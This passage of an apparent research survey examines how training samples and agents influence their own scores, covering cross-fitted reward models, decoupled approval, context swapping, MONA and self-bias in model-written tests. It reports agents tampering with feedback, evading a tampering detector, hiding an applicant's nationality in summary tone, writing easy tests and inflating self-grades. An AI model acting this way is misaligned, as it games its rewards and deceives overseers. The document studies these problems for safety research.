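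| Rubric Dropout | None | No |

If developers score each batch before using it to update the standard, the standard stays only one step behind the policy and no output helps set its own score. SAVE reverses this order by updating the reward model on a batch before training the policy on the new rewards for that batch.

DR Tulu is harder to change because its rubric writer learns from several answers to the same prompt. Cross-fitting could still work, but this is an inference, and none of these papers tests such a design.

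1. Sample eight answers to a prompt and divide them at random into two folds of four.
2. Write new criteria from each fold separately.
3. Score each fold using the permanent criteria and the new criteria from the other fold.
4. Compare each answer only with the others in its fold, since the two folds face different criteria.
5. After the policy update, store both sets of new criteria for the next time the prompt appears.

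In the medical-trial example, the criterion for citing the trial would apply only to the other fold, where no answer cites it. It would lower all four scores equally and leave their ranking unchanged. A valuable discovery would also lose its immediate bonus, but the stored criterion could raise the scores of later answers that include it.

The rubric writer would also miss some faults. If a quarter of the policy's answers contain irrelevant code, a group of eight has a 90% chance of including at least one such answer, but a fold of four has only a 68% chance. Developers could instead generate extra answers just for writing the rubric. The same criteria would then apply to all the scored answers, but each prompt would need more samples.

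Neither version removes shared-source influence, because the new criteria still come from the same policy's answers. Developers could limit it by keeping some criteria from outside sources, as DR Tulu does. They could also use a second judge that is kept out of training to check whether the gap between the training score and the gold score is growing. Comparing the cross-fitted version of DR Tulu with the original would show how much own-sample influence matters there, and whether removing it is worth the missed faults and delayed rewards.

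## Does scoring samples with a model that never saw them help?

Few experiments have measured how own-sample influence affects training, but in one widely used algorithm the effect is simple enough to calculate exactly.

### An answer compared with an average that includes it

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the algorithm used in the Rubric Dropout experiments, samples K answers to a prompt and gives each a reward. Training makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. This average is called the *baseline*, and an answer's reward minus the baseline is its *advantage*. Because the average includes the answer's own reward, a high reward raises the baseline it is compared with. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) avoids this by comparing each answer's reward with the average reward of the other K − 1 answers.

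Let R_i be the reward of answer i, R̄ the group's average and b_i the average of the other answers. Then

R̄ = (1/K) R_i + ((K − 1)/K) b_i,

and subtracting this from R_i gives

R_i − R̄ = ((K − 1)/K) (R_i − b_i).

GRPO's advantage is therefore always (K − 1)/K times RLOO's. Suppose K is 4 and only one answer is correct.

| Answer | Reward | GRPO baseline | GRPO advantage | RLOO baseline | RLOO advantage |
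|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 1 |
| Each wrong answer | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.33 | −0.33 |

Both algorithms push the policy in the same direction, but GRPO's push is a quarter weaker. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) call the bias "not too problematic" for this reason in *Le Critique*. Developers make up for the difference when they set the learning rate, as Han and Hu (2026) point out in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*. If training includes a separate penalty for moving away from the starting model, GRPO makes that penalty relatively stronger, but developers can correct for this too.

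RLOO's baseline leaves the average update unchanged for much the same reason that cross-fitting works. Each update multiplies an answer's advantage by the direction that makes the answer more likely. These directions average to zero over all the answers the policy might give, so subtracting a number that doesn't depend on the answer doesn't change the average update. GRPO's baseline includes the answer's own reward, so it absorbs 1/K of that reward and shrinks the average update by the same fraction, much as the leaky model that Chernozhukov and colleagues constructed absorbs part of each outcome. The shrinkage ruined the economist's estimate, which had to get the size of the effect right, but training depends mainly on the update's direction. This comparison is an inference.

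The factor is the same for every prompt only if all groups have the same size. In *Dr. Kernel*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write fast programs for graphics chips over three rounds of revision. Some attempts end early or run out of room, so groups in later rounds can be smaller. GRPO weakens the update by about 6% when a group has 16 valid attempts and by half when it has two. In every round, training with a leave-one-out baseline produced more programs that were correct and at least as fast as the reference code than GRPO did, and GRPO stopped improving after about 200 training steps. A 6% change would hardly explain this, so if the baseline was responsible, many of the later groups were probably small.

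### Dividing by the standard deviation

The original GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.43, so the advantages become 1.73 and −0.58. Dividing RLOO's advantages by their own standard deviation gives the same numbers, so the factor of (K − 1)/K cancels out.

But dividing by the standard deviation lets an answer influence its own score in another way. If the correct answer earned 10 points instead of 1, its lead over the average and the standard deviation would both be ten times as large, so its advantage would still be 1.73. Leaving the answer out of the standard deviation wouldn't solve this, because the other three rewards are all 0 and the calculation would divide by zero.

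The division also changes how much each prompt counts. With 16 answers and rewards of 0 or 1, it doubles the advantages when half the answers are correct and roughly quadruples them when only one is. The policy therefore learns more from prompts it nearly always gets wrong or nearly always gets right than it would without the division.

A baseline can leave out the answer being scored and still use the other answers. Venkatraman and colleagues trained a model to predict an answer's final reward before the policy had finished writing it, and used the predictions as the baseline. On a task about the inputs and outputs of programs, this did slightly worse than GRPO's plain average of the rewards. When they also showed the model the other three answers and their rewards, it did better than the average.

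### Double Q-learning

Reinforcement learning researchers found a more harmful form of own-sample influence long before RLHF. In Q-learning, an agent estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring, and updates these estimates using the highest one in the next situation. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability. The higher estimate is −1 only when both are too low, which happens a quarter of the time, and is 1 otherwise, so it averages 0.5. This bias arises because the agent tends to choose an action whose estimate is too high, and then relies on that same estimate to value the action.

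Double Q-learning, which Hado van Hasselt introduced in 2010, keeps two sets of estimates that learn from different experiences, and uses one to select the action and the other to evaluate it. In the example, the second estimate averages 0 because its errors are independent of the choice. When the actions differ in value, the method can underestimate the best action's value, since the first set sometimes selects a worse action. A later version for neural networks uses an older copy of the same network for the second estimate, so the two sets of errors are only partly independent.

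### A robot's critic that scores only unfamiliar episodes

The most direct test of cross-fitting in policy training comes from robotics. In *PAVE*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to control a robot using camera images and written instructions. The policy learns from demonstrations and from recordings of its own attempts, including failed ones. These recordings are called episodes. A separate model, the *critic*, predicts how well the rest of an episode will go. Each of the three training rounds has these steps:

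1. Collect 96 new episodes and add them to the earlier ones.
2. Divide the episodes into two folds and fit a critic to each.
3. Use each critic to score the other fold's episodes, 20 actions at a time. The score is the reward earned during those actions, plus the critic's prediction at the end, minus its prediction at the start.
4. Label the top 30% of these stretches in each task "positive" and the rest "negative".
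5. Train the policy on all of them, with the label as part of its input.

When the robot is in use, it always receives the positive label.

A critic that had memorised an episode would give useless scores. Suppose the robot loses one point per action and finishes a task in 100 actions. After 40 actions it has 60 points left to lose, and after 60 actions it has 40. A critic that had memorised the episode would predict −60 and then −40, so the 20 actions in between would score −20 − 40 + 60 = 0. Every other stretch would also score 0, whether the robot moved well or badly. A critic that wasn't trained on the episode might predict −75 and then −45, because most attempts are slower. The same 20 actions would then score −20 − 45 + 75 = 10, because the robot progressed faster than predicted. Zhao and colleagues describe memorisation as a possible failure and don't claim to have observed it.

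The success rates come from two sets of simulated tasks. LIBERO-Plus varies conditions such as camera angle and lighting, and RoboTwin Random has 20 tasks in randomised scenes. The table gives the mean success rate and standard deviation over five training runs.

| Scoring | Updates per critic | Total critic updates | LIBERO-Plus | RoboTwin Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 8,000 | 8,000 | 84.8% ± 1.1 | 43.4% ± 1.7 |
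| Two folds | 8,000 | 16,000 | 87.0% ± 0.7 | 45.2% ± 0.7 |
| Five folds | 8,000 | 40,000 | 84.7% ± 0.8 | 43.3% ± 1.5 |
| Two folds, same total | 4,000 | 8,000 | 84.1% ± 0.8 | 42.7% ± 1.3 |

Using two folds raised success by 2.2 points on LIBERO-Plus and 1.8 on RoboTwin. If the runs are independent, these gains are nearly four and just over two standard errors, respectively. But using two folds also doubled the total critic training. When Zhao and colleagues halved the updates per critic to make the totals equal, success was 0.7 points lower than without a split on both benchmarks, a difference small enough to be noise.

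In this control, the one critic that scores each episode had half the usual number of updates, which a supporter of splitting could call unfair. But the amount of training, measured in passes through the data, might explain the whole table. With a fixed batch size, a critic that makes 8,000 updates on half the episodes makes twice as many passes through its data as one that makes 8,000 updates on all of them. With five folds, it makes only 1.25 times as many, and in the equal-total version it makes the same number as without a split. Only the version with twice as many passes did clearly better.

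This explanation is an inference. Testing it would require training an unsplit critic for 16,000 updates, and Zhao and colleagues don't report that experiment. If that critic also produced a policy with about 87% success, the gain would come from extra training. If success fell because the critic memorised more, the case for splitting would be much stronger.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the critics on episodes that none of them had trained on, so own-sample influence can't directly explain the differences in their errors. On outcomes ranging from −1 to 0, the two-fold critics had an average error of 0.048, compared with 0.054 without a split. Their calibration error, which compares average predictions with average outcomes across ten groups, was 0.025 instead of 0.039. The five-fold critics did slightly better, at 0.047 and 0.024, but the policy trained with them was no better than the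 one trained without a split.

This policy seems very sensitive to small changes in the labels. The reported overlaps imply that about 14% of the positive labels changed without a split and about 6% with five folds. Each change came with a drop of more than two points on LIBERO-Plus. Labelling the top 20% or 40% as positive, instead of 30%, lowered the score slightly more. Removing the split therefore lowered the score no more than changing an ordinary setting did.

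Even if the gain from two-fold cross-fitting is real, the method addresses only a sample's influence on the critic that scores it. Both critics still learn from the same mixture of past policies, and Zhao and colleagues say that cross-fitting doesn't make the critics' scores unbiased.

### Correcting a cheap judge with a few trusted labels

Measuring a fixed policy is closer to the problem statisticians designed cross-fitting for. Aslan (2024), in a bachelor's thesis on double-dipping in reinforcement learning, used cross-fitting to estimate a policy's performance from data that other policies had collected. It reduced error, bias and variance, especially with five folds.

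Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, applied cross-fitting to language models. They wanted to estimate the average quality of a model's answers without paying for a trusted label on each one. GPT-4.1 nano judged every answer, and GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, supplied the trusted labels. Using a small labelled sample, they fitted a calibration function f that turns the cheap judge's score S into a prediction of the trusted score Y. Their estimate of average quality is

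(1/n) Σ f(S_i) + (1/m) Σ (Y_i − f^(−i)(S_i)).

The first sum covers all n answers and the second covers the m labelled ones. The function f^(−i) is trained on folds that exclude answer i and any other answers to the same prompt. If the average prediction is 0.70 and the trusted labels average 0.02 below the held-out predictions, the estimate is 0.68.

Cross-fitting is essential to the second sum. The calibration method makes the average prediction on the labelled answers exactly equal to the average label, so a correction that used the full function f would always be zero, however badly f performed on new answers. With held-out predictions, the correction can reflect an error.

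The main test used 4,961 prompts and five model configurations. When Landesberg and Narayan treated the cheap judge's raw scores as true quality, none of their 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in 50 repetitions. About 95% did when they used calibration, the correction and a bootstrap that refits the calibration function on many resampled data sets.

Cross-fitting can't explain the whole improvement, because the 0% result involved no calibration. The method of calculating the intervals also matters. Calibrated intervals that ignored uncertainty about f contained the true value only 15–52% of the time. Accounting for that uncertainty with a simpler method raised this to 70–89%, and the bootstrap with the cross-fitted correction reached 93–99%. This last step changed both the correction and the way of measuring uncertainty, so it doesn't isolate the effect of cross-fitting either.

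The calibration also failed on one configuration, which Landesberg and Narayan had designed to give confusing, low-quality answers. They fitted f to labelled answers from an ordinary Llama model and then applied it to the other configurations. It worked for a larger model, a changed system prompt and the original model with a different random seed, but it overestimated the quality of the deliberately unhelpful configuration by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. They left this configuration out of the coverage figures.

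The unhelpful answers were not used to fit f, so this error involved neither own-sample nor shared-source influence. The relationship between the cheap score and the trusted one had changed, and holding out more data from the Llama model wouldn't have revealed that. Landesberg and Narayan recommend collecting about 50–200 trusted labels for each new policy to check whether the calibration still holds. In a separate test on coding problems, they found a smaller but statistically significant error when GPT-4o-mini judged its own answers.

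### The closest tests on language models

There seems to be no published test of a cross-fitted reward model in language-model training. The nearest method is in *Lightning OPD 2.0* (Wu, Han and Cai, 2026), where a stronger "teacher" model scores each token, or piece of text, that the policy writes. A token's score depends on how much higher or lower its probability is under the teacher than under the policy's starting version. Some of the differences between the two models concern reasoning, but others are only about style, such as a preference for different linking words.

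Wu and colleagues try to remove the part of the disagreement that is only about style. They divide the policy's answers into folds by prompt and use the other folds to predict each token's score in two ways. One prediction is based on the token itself, and the other on its position in the answer and how unlikely it is under the starting policy. They average the two predictions and subtract the result from the token's actual score. If the teacher's score for "therefore" is −2 and the average prediction is −1.6, the policy receives a penalty of only 0.4.

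Without cross-fitting, a rare word's own score could dominate its prediction and cancel much of the useful signal. The full correction raised average mathematics scores by 3.1 points for one starting model and 1.0 for another, and coding scores by 1.4 points for both. These gains come from the whole correction, so they don't measure the effect of cross-fitting alone.

Wu and colleagues use folds in almost the opposite way from a cross-fitted reward model, which rewards habits that look good in the other folds. They treat whatever those folds can predict as probably style and remove it. This could reduce one kind of shared-source influence, although they acknowledge that some of what they remove may not be style.

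Other research uses different models to set the standard for judging the policy. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) trains a policy on those of its own mathematics solutions that match an agreed answer. On every benchmark, taking that answer from other models worked at least as well as taking it from a majority of the policy's own solutions. In one experiment, using other models raised accuracy on a mathematics test by 8.5 points, about 81% of the gain from using the correct answers. The paper doesn't estimate random variation in these results, and replacing the policy's votes removes both kinds of influence at once.

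Leaving out only an answer's own vote would often change nothing. If five of eight solutions share the same wrong answer, each of the five still has four others that agree with it and three that don't.

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) describes fitting several reward models to different splits of the data. Differences between their scores help identify answers unlike the training data, which is a different purpose from scoring each sample with a model that never saw it. This method would probably miss a habit that appears in every split.

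### An experiment that would settle the question

PAVE's results are hard to interpret because adding folds also changed how much training each critic received. An experiment on language models could avoid this by using the same two reward models in both conditions. The design below is an inference from the problems in the existing tests.

1. Sample several answers to each prompt from one policy and collect preferences between them. Reverse a random 10% of the preferences, so that there are known errors for a reward model to memorise.
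2. Divide the prompts into two folds and fit a reward model to each.
3. In the first condition, have each reward model score its own fold. In the second, have each score the other fold.
4. Train one copy of the policy on each set of scores. Compare answers only with others to the same prompt, because the two reward models' scores may differ by a constant.
5. Use gold scores to compare new answers from the two trained policies.

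Both conditions would use the same answers, reward models and amount of training, and would differ only in which reward model scores which answers. The policy has to train on the labelled answers, because a new answer has no label that could have influenced its own score. The result would therefore apply more to methods that reuse samples, such as SAVE, than to ordinary RLHF.

The researchers should run the experiment with reward models trained for one pass over the data, as is usual, and again with reward models trained for many passes. If swapping the folds helps only in the second case, training for a single pass may already be enough protection. They should also test one reward model fitted to all the comparisons, since most developers would use that instead of two fitted to less data. If it produces a better policy than the swapped pair, the extra data helps more than the split.

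The researchers could measure shared-source influence by adding a reward model fitted to a different policy's answers to the same prompts. They could also give the original policy a harmless habit, as Hahm and colleagues did with the word "AI". Swapping the folds should reduce the effect of the reversed preferences but leave most of the reward for the habit.

A university group could probably afford a small version. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) uses reward models with 1.7 billion parameters and 5,997 comparisons each, along with two gold models whose scores never enter the reward. Each reinforcement learning run uses four A100 GPUs, while scoring, sampling and reward-model training took less than 100 GPU-hours altogether. Repeating the runs may be the larger expense. If results vary between runs by about one percentage point, as they did for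 PAVE on LIBERO-Plus, the experiment would need about 16 runs per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference.

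## Can an agent be cut off from the feedback it causes?

A split protects scores that come from existing data, but an agent that acts in the world can also change how people or instruments score it. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a personal assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied they are. The assistant may learn to make the user easier to please, for instance by encouraging a habit of giving high ratings. That habit then affects the ratings in every fold. Changing the feedback process in this way is called *tampering*.

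Two designs from 2020 separate an agent from the feedback it causes. Decoupled approval rates the agent on an action other than the one it took, and context swapping moves each learner out of the environment it has just changed. Their connection to cross-fitting is an inference.

### Acting on one sample and learning from another

In decoupled approval, a supervisor rates individual actions. The supervisor considers an action's long-term consequences when giving this rating, called *approval*, so training can ignore later ratings.

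1. The agent observes its situation and draws two actions independently from its policy.
2. It carries out the first.
3. The supervisor rates the second, called the *query*, as a response to the same situation.
4. Training adjusts the probability of the query according to the rating the agent receives.

Uesato and colleagues illustrate this with two actions, which can be thought of as working and tampering. The supervisor gives working a 1 and tampering a 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever rating the agent receives on that step. An agent rated on its own action gets 1 for working and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. With decoupling, it receives the following ratings.

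| Action taken | Rating if the query is working | Rating if the query is tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 0 |
| Tamper | 11 | 10 |

Working gets one point more than tampering in both rows. If the agent tampers half the time, ratings average 6 for queries about working and 5 for queries about tampering, so training favours working. Tampering still inflates the ratings, but it no longer gets a higher rating than working as a result.

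### What the guarantee requires

The guarantee is simplest for *policy gradient* methods, the family that includes GRPO and RLOO. Let δ(s, k) be the true approval of query k in situation s, c the amount that the action taken adds to the rating, and ∇log π(k|s) the direction that makes k more likely. The average update is

E[(δ(s, k) + c) ∇log π(k|s)] = E[δ(s, k) ∇log π(k|s)] + E[c] · E[∇log π(k|s)].

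As with RLOO's baseline, the directions average to zero, so the last term vanishes and the average update is what it would be with honest ratings.

Separating c from the query in this way requires the agent to draw the action and the query independently, and the corruption to add the same amount to the rating of every query. A button that raises all ratings by 10 meets the second condition. Some assumption about the corruption is unavoidable, because if tampering replaced every rating with the same number, the agent would learn nothing about what the supervisor wants. But Uesato and colleagues think that assuming the same added amount for every query is too strong for many real settings.

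The guarantee also covers only the average update. In the example, a rating for working can be 1 or 11, so the noise from tampering is much larger than the one-point difference the agent has to learn. Across 100 runs from random starting points, agents trained with the decoupled policy gradient favored working for more than 80% of the training steps in 95% of runs, while those trained with the ordinary version did so in none.

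Q-learning needs a further correction because it averages ratings over time while the policy changes. Suppose the agent tampers on 90% of steps in the first half of training and 10% in the second. Most queries about tampering then come from the first half, when tampering inflates most ratings. Those queries would average 8.2, while queries about working would average 2.8. The action being queried and the action that affects the rating are independent at each step, but they become correlated over training because the same changing policy produces both.

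Uesato and colleagues correct for this by giving a rating less weight when the policy was more likely to ask about that action. In this example, the weighted averages are 5 for tampering and 6 for working. With the correction, the agent preferred working for more than 80% of the steps in 98% of runs, compared with 15% of runs without it and none when the agent received ratings for its own actions.

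### Tampering in a simulated room

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated 3D world in which agents can interfere with their feedback. In the experiments with decoupled approval, the distance between two blocks encoded each rating, and the agent could push or throw the blocks. The main task was to collect small apples worth 1 point each and then stand on a sensor, which opened a door to a large apple worth 10. An episode counted as tampering if the true and observed ratings ever differed by more than 10.

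| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| True rewards that the agent couldn't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

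The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% is probably accidental. Decoupling brought the policy gradient agent down to the same level. But most of the fall from 78% came from the switch to approval, which both stopped the agent from learning to set up later chances to tamper and gave it ratings from a network trained on the true rewards. On a second task, where that network had also learned to avoid tampering, the approval agents tampered in 1% of episodes without decoupling and 1–3% with it.

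The tampering detector worked well on an agent that hadn't trained against it. The agent trained against it learned to nudge the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. Decoupled approval has the considerable advantage of not depending on recognising tampering.

The difference was larger in 1,000 randomly generated problems with ten situations and four actions each. The decoupled policy gradient earned more than 80% of the supervising agent's true return in every problem, while the ordinary approval version did so in 35% of them.

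Supervising the agent would be harder for people than for the network, because they would have to rate actions that the agent never carried out, without seeing the results. The agents in the 3D world also trained for roughly 100 million steps.

### Actions that raise only their own approval

Uesato and colleagues call an action *self-aggrandising* if it raises the ratings of queries about that same action. For example, an assistant might persuade its user that flattery is helpful. The user would then rate flattery, but not other kinds of answer, more highly.

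Suppose tampering in the two-action example adds 10 only to the feedback on queries about tampering. If the agent tampers with probability p, the feedback on those queries averages 10p, while the feedback on queries about working is always 1. Training then favours tampering whenever p is above 10%. An agent that starts at 5% will usually learn to stop, and one that starts at 20% will usually learn to tamper more. Without decoupling, training would favour tampering at any starting probability. This fits Uesato and colleagues' suggestion that decoupling may still work if self-aggrandising actions are rare enough.

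Decoupling removes own-sample influence, because an action no longer changes its own rating. Shared-source influence remains, because the action still changes the rating of another action from the same policy. This does no harm on average if the action raises every query's rating equally, but a self-aggrandising action raises the ratings of actions like itself.

### Learners that change their own inputs

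An agent can also gain by changing the situations it will meet next. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a news service that predicts which articles people will click. The service can become more accurate by predicting better or by driving away the readers who are hardest to predict. Driving readers away is a case of *auto-induced distributional shift*, where a system's behaviour changes its own inputs. Such a shift isn't always bad, since a collision warning that prevents a crash also changes the system's later inputs.

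A system that learns only from its immediate results might never discover the benefit of driving readers away. Krueger and colleagues tested whether a second layer of training could reveal it. They used *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%.

One test was a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each learner plays against its own previous move.

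| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next one by a full point. In this test, cooperation is the unwanted behaviour, because it means giving up reward now to create better conditions later. Learners trained only on immediate reward almost always defected, as intended. With population-based training, large populations and frequent copying often led to cooperation. A learner that defects gains half a point now but misses the extra point on its next reward, so a learner that cooperated can take its place.

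### Rotating the learners

*Context swapping* breaks this link by running N learners in N copies of the environment and moving them after every step. At step t, learner i is in environment

j = (i + t) mod N,

where "mod N" means that the count returns to 0 after N − 1. With three learners, the rotation looks like this.

| Step | Environment 0 | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Learner 0 | Learner 1 | Learner 2 |
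| 1 | Learner 2 | Learner 0 | Learner 1 |
| 2 | Learner 1 | Learner 2 | Learner 0 |

If learner 0 cooperates at step 0, it is worse off and learner 2 benefits. Learner 0 returns to environment 0 at step 3. Krueger and colleagues therefore recommend using more learners than there are steps between rounds of copying, so that no learner returns to an environment before the next round.

Swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without population-based training. The main exception was a population of ten with copying after every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Swapping also worked in a separate prediction test, where a deliberately bad guess made a later number easier to predict.

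Swapping failed in a simulated news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Reading an article increased a reader's interest in similar ones, and readers who liked what they saw became more likely to return. Population-based training made the 20 recommenders accurate sooner, but it also changed the readers faster. Swapping didn't noticeably reduce this change, and without population-based training it mainly made learning harder. Krueger and colleagues think the method was unsuitable because the copies of the service had diverged, so a good recommendation in one could be a bad one in another.

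The method also assumes that the copies don't influence one another. This might not hold for a real news service that rotated its recommenders between cities. If readers in different cities share articles, a recommender could influence readers in a city before it is moved there.

### Do identical learners undermine the swap?

With swapping, each learner inherits conditions created by another. If all the learners behave alike, those conditions may be much the same as the ones it would have created itself. Krueger and colleagues don't seem to discuss this objection, so it is an inference from their game.

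Suppose a learner cooperates with probability a, and the learners it follows cooperate with probability q. Its average reward is

q − a/2 − 1/2.

If the learner changes only its own behaviour, cooperating more lowers its reward. But if all the learners change together, q equals a, and the average reward becomes (a − 1)/2, which rises as they cooperate more. How training assigns credit determines which case applies.

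Population-based training compares learners within a group, so similarity alone doesn't help cooperators. Suppose k of the N learners always cooperate, the rest always defect, and their order in the rotation is random. A cooperator follows another cooperator with probability (k − 1)/(N − 1), while a defector follows one with probability k/(N − 1). On average, a cooperator therefore earns 1/2 + 1/(N − 1) less than a defector, or 0.61 points less with ten learners. This holds even if most of the learners are copies of one another. But if a developer trained several groups and kept the one with the highest average reward, a group of cooperators would beat a group of defectors, because it would earn 0 per step instead of −0.5.

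A policy gradient that uses only immediate rewards is also safe on average, even if all N learners share one policy. The inherited conditions don't depend on the action the learner is about to take, so their effect averages out, just as the corruption does in decoupled approval.

Q-learning is more vulnerable. Krueger and colleagues found that it could learn to cooperate without population-based training. From a starting point they chose to make this possible, it cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. An agent that has been cooperating is usually in good conditions, so its estimates associate cooperation with good rewards. Swapping prevented this in every run they report. But if the swapped learners shared one set of estimates, they would tend to cooperate at the same time, and the association could return.

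This matters for language models because developers often run one policy in many episodes at once, so the learners would be identical from the start. As with the colluding film bidders, each could benefit from what the others do. A capable model might also work out that its copies will probably make the same choice. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier work produced cooperation between self-interested agents that account for how the others learn. Training that rewards only defection may not stop a model from cooperating if it already has a reason to.

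### What followed in 2025 and 2026

Later research has developed approval and short-sighted training more than the two separation methods. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) train an agent on the immediate reward for each action plus an overseer's judgement of how useful that action will be later. They regard decoupled approval as a related idea that relies on stronger assumptions. MONA prevents an action from earning credit for the rewards that come after it, rather than drawing a separate query.

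One MONA experiment closely resembles a model helping to set its own standard. A Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code that was rewarded for passing those tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but very easy tests. With MONA, the model scored lower on its own tests but higher on separate, high-quality ones, because the reward for the code did not count toward the test-writing step.

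Another experiment, by Farquhar and colleagues, shows the limits of handing the next step to a different model. An agent summarised a loan application, and a frozen model made the lending decision from the summary alone. The agent was not supposed to reveal the applicant's nationality, which predicted the correct decision perfectly in these artificial data. The agent received credit for the result and learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summary, and the frozen model responded to it. Context swapping could presumably fail in the same way if a learner received credit for its successor's reward.

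MONA doesn't prevent an agent from manipulating the overseer with a single action, and it may rule out good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems. They present it as preparation for much more capable ones.

It is also uncertain how well such methods work when the overseer is itself a trained model. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, studied a small grid world where an agent can block a camera to collect a reward twice. In the original MONA results, ordinary training produced this behaviour in 91.5% of cases, while MONA with a perfect overseer eliminated it and produced the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time. With a learned overseer, Heath's best run also had no cheating, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. These pilot runs had at most 3,072 training steps, compared with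 about a million in the original, so the agents may not have trained long enough to learn either behaviour.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) tested a simpler separation on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models answered a question and then graded their own answer. In one condition that grade was the reward, and in another the reward came from an outside measure. On summaries, the average self-grade exceeded measured quality by about 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the self-grade was the reward, and by about 0.55 when it wasn't. Separating the two removed roughly two-fifths of the inflation, and the rest was overconfidence that didn't depend on the reward. Africa and Ting warn that a more capable model might still inflate its grades to influence whether developers deploy it.

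The problem lasts longer when agents rewrite their own software. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) examines changes to an agent's *harness*, the code around the model that lets it carry out tasks. Later versions keep these changes, so damage to the evaluation can accumulate. Giving each modified harness to a different agent, a form of context swapping, would help only if the agent that made the change got no credit for the other agent's score. The tampering could still spread if developers then adopted the highest-scoring harness for every agent.

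## Do models score too well on evaluations they wrote?

A model can affect its own score on a test by writing the questions, writing the answer key or judging the answers. An agent that tampers with its feedback has to act first, but a model that helps write a test can affect its score before it answers any questions. Large-scale use of model-written tests began in 2022 with *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, by Perez and colleagues.

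Developers now use model-written tests, such as Bloom's, to compare new models and look for unwanted behaviour. The model that writes a test affects what it covers. When Gupta and colleagues had different models write questions to test for political bias, GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral questions, while Grok 4 wrote more Democratic-leaning questions than any other model.

### A model's advantage on its own test

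A model may score high on its own test only because the test is easy. *Silencer* therefore divides the model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a set of reference models on the same test. Self-bias is this ratio on the model's own test minus the same ratio on a human-written test. Suppose a model gets 66% on its own test and the reference models average 60%, while on the human-written test both figures are 50%. The ratios are 1.1 and 1.0, so the model's self-bias is 0.1.

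In the main measurement, seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, each wrote a test and took all the tests. Average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. These models were also the reference models, so their ratios on the human test average exactly 1. A typical model therefore scored about 10% above the group's average on its own mathematics test and about 6% above on its own language test. Some of the models had apparently been trained on the human tests, which distorts their individual results but cancels out in these averages.

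*Silencer* then measured three possible causes separately.

| What the model contributed | Self-bias, mathematics | Self-bias, language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Style: it reworded human questions | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Topics: it wrote questions that another model reworded and answered | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Labels: it wrote the answer key for human questions | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| The whole test | 0.103 | 0.058 |

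Labels account for 67% of the three effects' total in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. The three effects add up to more than the bias of the whole test, so they probably overlap. Even so, having a model write only the answer key produced about nine-tenths of the full bias in mathematics and slightly more in language understanding.

### How a wrong answer key raises a score

Suppose models A and B each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, and A writes the answer key, which is wrong on 20 questions. When A takes the test, it repeats 15 of those mistakes and gets credit for them. Only one of B's wrong answers matches the key.

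| Model | Credit on the 80 questions with a correct key | Credit on the 20 with a wrong key | Score | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | 15 | 90% | 80% |
| B | 64 | 1 | 65% | 80% |

A gains 10 points, and B loses 15 because the key marks 16 of B's correct answers as wrong. With A and B as the reference models, A's self-bias is 0.16.

*Silencer* proves that models agree with their own answer keys at least as often, on average, as with keys from randomly chosen models. For example, if model A picks the first of two options 70% of the time and model B picks it 30% of the time, each agrees with its own key with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58 and with the other's key with probability 0.42. The result holds only on average because an erratic model can agree more often with a consistent model's key than with its own.

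If wrong keys are the main problem, a test with a reliable key should show little self-bias, whoever wrote the questions. *SemVerBench* (Chen and Liu, 2026) is such a test, with 240 questions about whether a version of a software package meets a stated requirement. Claude, GPT and Gemini models proposed three-quarters of the questions, but two independent programs computed each answer, and Chen and Liu kept only questions on which the programs agreed. No model did significantly better on questions from its own maker's model, and Gemini did significantly worse. The largest advantage was ten points, for GPT-4.1. With only about 60 questions from each model, the test could easily have missed a smaller bias.

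### Writing the test and judging it

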